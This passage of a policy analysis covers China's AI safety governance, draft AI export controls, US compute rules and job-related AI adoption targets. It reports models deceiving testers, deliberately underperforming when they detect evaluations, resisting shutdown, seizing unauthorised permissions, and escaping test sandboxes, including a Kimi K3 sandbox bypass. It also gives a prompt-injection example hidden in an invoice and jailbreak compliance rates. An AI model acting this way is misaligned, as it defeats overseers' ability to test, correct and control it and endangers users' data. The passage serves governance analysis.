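| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities | Invented answers, poisoned training data, models that deceive testers, interrupted chip supplies |
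| Application | Mistakes, misuse and attacks when people use AI | Agents with excessive permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
| Secondary | Effects on society, culture, ethics and the environment | Disruption of social structures, AI escaping human control |

TC260 classes deceiving testers as an inherent risk, alongside invented answers and biased data. It warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions or resources nobody gave it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box describes some models that kept working after a user told them to shut down, and others that deliberately did worse once they detected an evaluation, or concealed what they had done. Some models under test have also broken out of isolated environments into real outside systems.

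TC260's use of these cases shows that its drafters follow foreign research and take it seriously. TC260 credits the cases to industry reports, so they are not evidence that Chinese laboratories have found the same behaviour in Chinese models. Its most important conclusion for regulation is that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety tests. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, a good score, including one in the filing procedure, is less reliable evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

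The preface warns more broadly that AI has begun to optimise and improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The drafters propose no limit on such research there. Elsewhere they describe an agent that oversteps its rules while pursuing a legitimate goal and starts a cyberattack of its own. In a severe case, they expect large-scale security incidents without warning.

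TC260 criticizes both closed and open-weight releases. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders struggle to audit them. Once a model's weights are open, other people can remove or weaken its safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once. TC260 is being frank about open weights, since many of China's leading developers publish theirs. In the television interview, the presenter said version 3.0 also sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models.

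### Innovation as the first task

The opening principles make promoting AI innovation and development the "first task". The same sentence calls preventing safety risks the starting point and the goal of the work. Chinese policy documents often join development and safety in this way, and a reader could take the sentence as an attempt to have both. The practical advice leans toward development. TC260 wants regulators to tolerate new uses and leave room for mistakes, for instance through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. (An engineer's sandbox is different, an isolated computer environment for running a program safely.)

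The drafters set some limits by calling for prompt action against dangers to national security and human survival, and for research into shared norms on "catastrophic" AI risks. But they do not explain what a regulator should do when a valuable model poses a small chance of a very large disaster, which is where the two goals conflict.

TC260 also puts foreign export controls in the inherent class. It accuses unnamed countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the global AI supply chain, which could make chips, software, tools and services unavailable. This is a real reliability problem, since a hospital that depends on a foreign service could lose it overnight. But a chip shortage does not make an AI system harder to control, and it may give people more time to study one. The listing makes more sense as industrial and foreign policy. It gives Chinese diplomats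 grounds to raise American chip controls in any conversation about safety.

The rest of the list is also wider than a typical American one. According to a commentary in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, it covers cognitive warfare, the loss of cultural diversity, and illegal information that threatens ideological security. The commentary also says that an annex on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. It concludes that Beijing sees AI as dangerous when it escapes the order of state and society, and sees American technology controls as one of the causes.

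### Grades of risk, and an annex for agents

The Framework is guidance, and ignoring it is not in itself an offence. Wen said so on television, but he also compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. He expected companies to follow it partly for that reason and partly because customers would trust them more if they did.

Under the Framework, companies and regulators should match their precautions to the level of risk. TC260 grades risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The same model might rank low when it summarises meetings for one office and high when it helps run a province's water supply. OhmyNews reports five grades, which industries are to adapt into their own detailed rules.

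Grading by use works well for ordinary products but less well for a new frontier model, because its developer cannot foresee every use and may run it internally before selling it. How well a grading system handles frontier models therefore depends largely on how much weight the regulator gives to capability.

Under the agent annex, according to OhmyNews, each agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its job requires, and human approval for high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. China already has a guidance document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026.

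These measures limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake or someone tricks it. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction in an invoice that tells a company's accounting agent to send customer records to an outside address. If the agent can read invoices but cannot open customer records, the trick fails. The measures protect less against a model that finds a flaw in the permission system itself, which is what most worries the drafters elsewhere in the document.

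In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on China National Radio's website, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre acknowledges that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards in models. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says the drafters want companies to conduct assessments, third parties to run checks and regulators to carry out spot checks.

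### The agent policy of May 2026

On 8 May 2026, four months before version 3.0, the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates it. The ministries distinguish three kinds of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation
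- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Users have the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say over them. An agent must stay within the authority its user has given it. The ministries ask for clear boundaries between decisions an agent may make alone, decisions that need the user's approval and decisions it may not make, but they leave others to set those boundaries. For example, a small firm might let an agent sort invoices alone, require approval for every payment and forbid it to borrow money.

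The final say is useful only if the user can exercise it in time, and an agent may make hundreds of decisions an hour. The ministries therefore also want tools that detect improper behaviour, intervene to block it and help systems recover. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, drawing on Reuters, presents this as a requirement for developers. In the translation it reads more like a goal for research and engineering, because it appears in a passage on improving the tools for building agents.

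The failures they have in mind are mostly commercial and practical. Lawyers writing for Mondaq describe a customer service agent that should only look up orders but has enough access to issue refunds. In another of their examples, someone contaminates a medical database, which leads a treatment agent to change a patient's medication, and a nursing agent then spreads the error to many more patients. Neither agent needs unusual abilities or hostile aims for this to happen.

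The ministries propose stricter treatment for sensitive sectors, where the CAC and the relevant regulators would decide which uses to permit and could require filings, tests and product recalls. For entertainment and ordinary office work, the policy relies on companies to assess themselves and on platforms to supervise the agents they host. Industry groups may also rate companies' conduct under a voluntary scheme, which could penalise a firm for concealing a defect.

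The Mondaq lawyers classify the text as a policy document. Some summaries call it enforceable from 15 July 2026, but that seems to be a mix-up with the rules for AI companions, which took effect that day. The lawyers warn that, whatever the policy's status, a firm that gives an agent too much access could face claims for breach of contract or negligence, and penalties under data protection law.

China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, Outlook India reports. A mandatory standard binds companies by itself, unlike the recommended standards and guidance documents that make up most of TC260's work on AI. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. In April, TC260 listed agent safety among its priorities for 2026, according to AI Safety in China, and its new working group on AI safety will handle much of the drafting.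 The committee has also published a 90-page study of the risks of autonomous agents, according to Concordia AI's newsletter.

A mandatory standard could cover only the commercial failures that the lawyers describe, or it could also cover agents that evade their controls. Chinese experts disagree about how seriously to take the danger of evasion. Geopolitechs reports that many think American scenarios assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". They argue that people can still cap an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off.

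This is a good argument against a story in which an agent simply decides to take over, but it is weaker against the cases in version 3.0, where models took permissions nobody had given them and resisted shutdown. At least some regulators seem to agree. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get around safety limits and attack real systems.

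### Who can test for these dangers

China has several organisations that study frontier risk, but no single public institute like Britain's AI Security Institute. The nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched at the AI summit in France in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's "self-described counterpart" to the foreign institutes and notes that little had been published about it. Its Chinese name includes the term "research network", which suggests it depends on its members for laboratories and staff.

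The association's role may also be shrinking. Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an international body that China has promoted, would replace the association as the main vehicle for China's safety diplomacy. TC260's version 3.0 slightly supports this prediction by naming the new organisation as a platform for international cooperation, but a diplomatic body cannot do the work of a testing laboratory.

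Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of models in seven areas, including cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The results date from July 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models, but the method comes much closer to testing for loss of control than the filing procedure does.

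The laboratory was still concerned in July 2026, when its assistant director, Hu Xia, said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that attacks involving AI had already occurred and that robots would bring further problems. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) reports his remarks and new findings from Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore.

Concordia AI monitored 47 frontier models from around the world and identified four new problems in 2026. Models can find software flaws by themselves and might exploit them. AI has begun to improve itself, with results that are hard to predict. Agents are spreading into the software of banks, hospitals and factories. AI has shortened some research cycles from years to days, leaving people much less time to review each step. Concordia AI's warnings about self-improvement and cyberattacks resemble what TC260 wrote two months later,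 though this does not prove one influenced the other.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, plays a central part in standards, safety evaluations and company commitments, according to AI Safety in China. One CAICT report presents the academy's first full results on the security of coding models and includes a category of "frontier risks". The category covers models that resist attempts to align them with human aims, and AI that develops self-awareness. CAICT's example of self-awareness is agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. The example is weak, since programs can exchange compressed signals without being aware of anything.

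CAICT writes in the foreword to its January 2026 safety governance report that defences are still at an exploratory stage, that testing has become harder and that traditional management methods do not fit AI well. Together with Wang Zhiwei's remarks, this suggests that China's difficulty is partly technical. Regulators could order companies to pass a loss-of-control test, but nobody, including Western institutes, has a test reliable enough to justify much confidence in a pass.

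### What companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies had endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments by early 2025, according to AI Safety in China. Such commitments can cover more than the rules do, because a company can apply them while it is still developing a model. It is hard to establish how far the signatories keep them. An outsider would need to see what tests a company ran, what it found and whether it delayed or changed a model as a result, and developers in any country have reasons to publish selectively.

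China has not proposed a way to close this gap from inside the companies. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* points out that Beijing has not followed the American developer Anthropic in advocating independent monitors within AI firms. Beijing instead relies on duties placed on developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing. But Wang Zhiwei said routine testing of safeguards was among the things still missing, so the public has little independent evidence that the promises have changed what companies do.

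### Tests of Chinese models abroad

Foreign governments have also tested Chinese models. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some measuring ability and others measuring how easily an attacker could misuse a model. When testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

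The American agency had an interest in the result, since the government had asked it to examine Chinese models and promotes American ones as an alternative. The gap is so wide that this interest probably doesn't explain all of it. But the test measured how well models resist people with bad intentions, which is different from whether a model escapes control by itself. It also covered models that are now more than a year old.

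In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed the testing sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. The incident shows that TC260's warning applies to a Chinese model as well as to the American ones that dominate Chinese commentary. One incident cannot show how often this would happen or whether Chinese models do it more than others.

Publishing weights also has safety benefits, because restrictions meant to stop attackers can hinder defenders who need capable tools. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

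### From Xi's speech to a possible law

Senior leaders have taken up the subject. One of China's seven top officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in early 2025, AI Safety in China reports. Xi Jinping went further in Shanghai in July 2026. He called for close attention to AI's inherent and secondary risks and said AI should "always remain under human control". TC260 used almost the same words in version 3.0. Xi's wording matters because lower-ranking officials can cite it when they ask for staff, money or new rules.

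Legislation has moved more slowly. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in late 2025, it added provisions on AI that created no new binding duties for developers, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter described this as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate one. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. His statement commits the government to studying legislation, which may or may not cover frontier models.

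### China's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development of frontier AI, and Elon Musk supported them. Chinese state media were suspicious. In editorials reported by CNA, the Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back, while China Daily saw a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

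China Daily published its editorial on 14 September, the day TC260 released version 3.0. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering" at a briefing that same Monday, but sounded more conciliatory on Tuesday. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and cited the new Framework as evidence of China's efforts. He also argued that no single country or company can solve the problem and that the United Nations should take the lead.

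The Chinese objection has some merit. Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* notes that Anthropic has said a slowdown must preserve America's lead over China. A Chinese official who accepted that condition would be agreeing to stay behind. But the objection concerns who would benefit from a slowdown, not whether both countries are developing AI faster than they can make it safe.

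Later that month, Xi and President Donald Trump met in Washington. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange due around November. The American trade representative compared the arrangement to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

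The two sides did not agree to slow development. Neither announcement mentioned chip export controls or distillation, which means training one company's model on the outputs of another's. Trump wrote during the visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. The two governments seem closer to each other on the pace of development than to the American executives who asked for it to slow.

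### Concern about control and the wish to catch up

The Chinese concern is probably sincere. TC260 wrote about loss of control in 2024, two years before the American executives' appeals, and has treated it more concretely in each version. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted gaps in testing on state media, which is awkward in a system that values a reputation for competence. A party that allows no rival centre of power also has an obvious motive to keep machines under human command. Tse, quoted by CNA, said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them.

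Much evidence also suggests that this concern comes second to catching up. The Framework puts innovation first and counts American export controls as a safety risk. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues describe an industry building around limits on its computing power, and a country in that position has little to gain from a pause. Geopolitechs describes the approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way". The foreign audience also matters. Version 3.0 appeared shortly before Xi's trip to Washington, and the Foreign Ministry used it to defend China's record the day after its release, although TC260 had released the earlier versions in the same month of the year, so the timing may have been routine.

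Both explanations are probably true. Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI and are willing to pay for research, standards and monitoring, but they have given much less sign that they would accept slower development. Public chatbots must refuse a set share of forbidden questions, including political ones, while version 3.0 sets no comparable binding threshold for resisting shutdown or deceiving testers. This fits the expectation of stricter rules for speech, though part of the difference is technical, since counting refusals is far easier than detecting deception.

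The mandatory agent standard could change this. It would seriously constrain developers if it required independent tests before they used a powerful agent internally and let regulators stop any agent that failed. If it covered only permissions, labels and activity logs in finished products, it would make agents more reliable but do little about the behaviour TC260 describes in its box of cases.

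## China: draft export controls on frontier models

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export limits for AI companies. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to transfer a leading model's weights or source code to anyone outside China, and it could not export certain hacking tools at all. The limits are not yet final, but companies must already register such exports in advance.

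### A draft, and a duty already in force

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* shows that it added battery manufacturing in July 2025. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that the catalogue now lists technologies whose global production China dominates, which gives Beijing leverage over other countries.

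Officials were discussing AI models with companies by early July. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm citing Reuters, reports that the talks covered open-weight and closed models, and that officials might make leaking model technology an offence under the National Security Law. Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026), citing the Financial Times, adds that MOFCOM asked companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign downloads of weights, and that it wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring leading start-ups. The large developers therefore had about three months' warning.

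The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026), proposed 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies that companies could not export and 17 that would need a licence. The firm still described the changes as a draft on 17 November, as did Bloomberg later that month.

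The registration duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any technology on the draft list, a company must tell MOFCOM who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. The duty applies when a company sells the technology to a foreign owner, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other situations. It also covers exports that were under way but not complete on 16 October. Registration gives officials notice before a transfer, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that it is not a licence.

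ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a temporary duty of this kind, and thinks the ministries want better data before they decide what to license. The rule on foreign control would close a gap exposed by Manus, a Chinese start-up that develops AI agents. After moving to Singapore, Manus agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had first moved its headquarters abroad.

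### Three tests for a restricted model

The licence requirement would cover a model's "core technology", which means its weights, important checkpoints saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for training it or running it faster. A model is restricted if it meets any one of three tests:

- a compute test, met by at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- a size test, met by at least 2 trillion parameters
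- a ranking test, met by a place in the world's top ten at the time of export

The ranking test is the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk, a model can be ranked by overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide user requests, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft refers to "mainstream" evaluators and large industrial platforms but names none, and leaderboards often disagree. A small, cheap model could be restricted solely because it is widely used. The same weights could need a licence in October but no longer need one by March, once newer models outranked them.

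Other entries depend on the training data. Chinese law singles out "important data", which could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked, and a more sensitive class called "core data". The draft would ban companies from exporting models they offer as services if they trained them on core data, and would require a licence if they trained them on important data. The licence requirement has exceptions, such as when the public can lawfully obtain the data. The Straits Times describes the size test as applying only to models trained on important data, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal and the American law firm Akin treat the size and data tests as separate.

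### Working the thresholds

Many Chinese developers build mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. For these models, the rule of thumb for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) counts only the parameters active for each token.

The figures usually given for Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, are 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. If they are right, then

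6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 3 per cent of the compute threshold. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP with the same number of active parameters, Moonshot would have had to train the model on about 520 trillion tokens.

Newer models are larger. Z.AI (Zhipu) designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The model would easily meet the size test, but whether it meets the compute test depends on how many parameters are active for each token. If all 3 trillion were active, training would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after 5.6 trillion tokens. If 100 billion were active and Z.AI used 20 trillion tokens, training would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold.

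The second case is closer to Chinese practice. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so no released Chinese model had met the compute test by 20 October 2026. Four had met the size test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The compute figure, which also appears in California's frontier AI law, is mainly meant for future models. For now, the size and ranking tests will determine which models need a licence.

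Developers can avoid the size test more easily than the ranking test, because they choose how many parameters a model has. Z.AI claims that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, a company could stay well below the threshold without giving up much ability. Alibaba, however, said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the threshold.

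### The ban on offensive cyber tools

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives the draft's list in English. The draft would bar companies from exporting AI technology that writes malicious code, adapts to evade defences or automatically produces new variants to avoid detection, if the technology meets set performance levels and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also bar them from exporting high-performance agents used in such sensitive settings.

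AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence if it meets certain benchmarks. Requiring a licence rather than banning export makes sense, because defenders look for the same flaws to repair them. But a general model that can find a flaw and write software can probably also write code to exploit it, so its developer would have to decide whether the model needs a licence or cannot be exported at all.

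That decision matters most for open-weight models. Akin describes easier procedures, including automatic licences, only for restricted technologies. A developer might therefore be unable to publish a model that writes malware well enough to come under the ban. Weakening the model's offensive abilities before release would reduce that risk.

### Whether publishing weights counts as export

MOFCOM said a transfer counts as export if restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Its answers to reporters, together with the draft, would treat a restricted model as follows:

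| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not an export of model technology |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of model technology |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Export, normally with a full licence |
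| As newly published weights | Automatic licence available |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Publishing the weights of a restricted model for the first time seems to count as export, since otherwise there would be nothing to license. MOFCOM says these automatic licences will let companies export more or less as soon as they report. Once the weights are public, they are no longer controlled, and anyone may pass them on.

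The temporary registration rules do not mention publication by name, but ChinaTalk points out that the form asks about exports made without a contract, which could describe posting weights online. The clearest evidence is a 22 October post, reported in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, in which a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed both open-source releases and overseas licensing. The post does not say which step required registration, but it suggests that officials wanted developers to know they could still publish, less than a week after the announcement had cast doubt on this.

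The exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules are final. Foreign users can keep the weights they already have but may not get later versions. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes this uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models.

### What companies did in November

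Several developers made their models less useful to hackers within weeks of the announcement. The Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson found that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber abilities and stronger defensive ones. Tencent removed cyber functions from Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

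They had good safety reasons. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level at which "it's actually possible to do harm". Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. Z.AI did this two months before the draft, so regulation cannot be the only cause.

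The draft probably still helped, since three of the largest developers made similar changes soon after the government proposed to ban exports of offensive tools, and the July consultations had given them time to prepare. But without published tests from before and after the changes, outsiders cannot tell how much hacking ability the companies removed. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, called removing hacking material from the training data a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect". Users who have a model's weights may also be able to restore some of the lost ability with further training.

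The draft explains Alibaba's decision to keep its flagship closed less well, because it offers an automatic licence for publication. Alibaba may have feared that the model's cyber abilities were too close to what the ban covers, or it may have wanted customers to pay. Publishing weights has won Chinese companies users and trust abroad, but it also lets other firms run the models without paying the developer. One closed flagship does not show that Chinese companies are giving up open weights, especially as DeepSeek and MiniMax released their weights after registering.

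### Safety, secrecy and commerce

MOFCOM gives safety as the first reason for the AI entries. It said that hostile groups could use AI-generated malware against infrastructure and government systems, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. Two proposed bans support this explanation because they cover technologies that could do great harm if misused. One covers offensive cyber tools, and the other, among the biomedical entries, covers techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new functions.

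Safety explains the controls on model weights less well. A regulator worried mainly about misuse would be strictest about publication, because nobody can recall published weights. But the draft is more lenient towards a company that publishes its weights than towards one that installs them for a single known customer. MOFCOM also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for protecting a commercial lead but not for preventing misuse, because a model that can help an attacker can still do so after a better one is released.

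Other entries suggest concern about state secrets. Even if a company keeps its training data in China, the model weights it sends abroad may reveal some of that data. The draft would also ban exports of certain systems for detecting synthetic media when data leave China, and require licences for high-performance voice recognition and for translation between Chinese and minority languages. Intelligence agencies and police can use these technologies, as can ordinary customers.

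In a 2020 speech that ChinaTalk quotes, Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security because it safeguards the core technologies China has developed itself. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets. Officials who hold this view might want to keep foreigners from using the models that are most effective at cyber operations.

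American policy gave Chinese officials a further reason for export controls, because Washington had already treated the ability to find software flaws as too sensitive to share. RANE reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos model at finding such flaws. MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors disagrees that it is routine, pointing out that AI, biotechnology and solar power are all industries in which China has a growing advantage.

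On balance, safety and state security seem to explain the bans, while commerce and bargaining power better explain the thresholds for weights. None of the proposed controls would require a company to test a model for danger, delay its release in China or limit its use inside the laboratory. The draft therefore does little to contradict the expectation that a government of this kind will avoid costly delays when safety is the only reason for them.

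MOFCOM also says it consulted leading companies, research institutes and industry groups beforehand. The exemptions for apps, programming interfaces and published technology mean the controls do not affect most of the companies' foreign business. The CAC similarly removed the most burdensome requirements from its earlier AI rules.

### The American rule on overseas computing

A month after China's announcement, the United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad, which let them train models on hardware they could not import. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence when a data centre outside the United States provides a company headquartered in China with this kind of computing power above a threshold, which The Business Times puts at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100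 chips. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

A developer with 750 H100 chips could train a model like Kimi K2, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about four months. This rough estimate assumes that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, and that the developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, for a total of about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. At that rate, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of China's largest so far, would take just over two years, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP more than ten. A company could still train useful models while staying below the American threshold, but it could not keep up with the frontier.

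Data centres already supplying such services have 90 days to get permission. Guidance of 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027 and says officials will decide case by case, according to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster.

Moonshot appears to be the most exposed, because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas access, which might delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It has also reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

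Z.AI's delay originally had other causes. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and one of Reuters' sources blamed part of the delay on American developers' defences against distillation. In September, Anthropic said it had found nearly 200 million exchanges with its models linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and other Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. The new rule could now push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

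These reports rest on anonymous sources, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of foreign computing power, which may not happen if Washington grants some licences. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation slow the later training that improves an existing model, while limits on computing power mainly affect the long first stage of training that a new flagship needs. Chan's account fits the reports on Moonshot better than those on Z.AI, whose delayed model is a new flagship.

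Any delays will be weak evidence of whether China is willing to slow down, because neither its government nor its companies chose them. The delays may also push developers towards Chinese hardware. Z.AI and DeepSeek already work with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones at first, and the Chinese industry to become harder to cut off later.

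## China: spreading AI while protecting jobs

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets for spreading AI through almost the whole economy. Fourteen months later it published guidelines to protect workers whose jobs AI might replace. The adoption targets have numbers and deadlines, but most of the guidelines' provisions for employers are voluntary. Ordinary labour law still restricts dismissals because of AI more than the guidelines do.

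### From national targets to local plans

Officials call the adoption policy AI Plus. Its founding document, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), names six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It wants China to complete its transition to an "intelligent economy" and smart society by 2035.

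The passage that sets these targets does not define the penetration rate. It could mean the share of people who own an AI-enabled phone, the share of companies that use agents, or something else. The first would be much easier to raise, because people replace their phones every few years anyway.

Ministries then turned the policy into numerical targets. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) aims for 1,000 advanced industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical uses and 1,000 model companies by 2027. The industry ministry (MIIT) wrote it with seven other agencies, which did not include the labour ministry.

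Local governments copy the national targets and add their own. 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), Chongqing city's AI plan, repeats the 90 per cent target and adds a target of a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. Guangdong, a manufacturing province, had started before AI Plus. Its *“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）* (2025) lists 30 types of use, ten of them in manufacturing, and tells departments to find and publicise successful examples.

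To help meet these targets, MIIT encourages local governments to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of computing power and AI models. It also wants large state-owned companies to try new uses first.

The way local officials earn promotion adds to the pressure. They answer to Party superiors rather than voters, and economic growth has long counted in their favour. A mayor can report new agents, model factories and industrial revenue within a year, but it is much harder to take credit for jobs that AI did not eliminate.

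The State Council's 2025 AI Plus policy also calls for assessing employment risks, steering innovation towards work that creates jobs and choosing a suitable level of automation in manufacturing, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. Hunan province repeated the first two measures in its local plan that October. But AI Plus sets no numerical limit on job losses, although it has targets for AI adoption. Setting adoption targets and helping companies meet them fits the expectation that governments of this kind will adopt AI fast.

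### How much AI companies use

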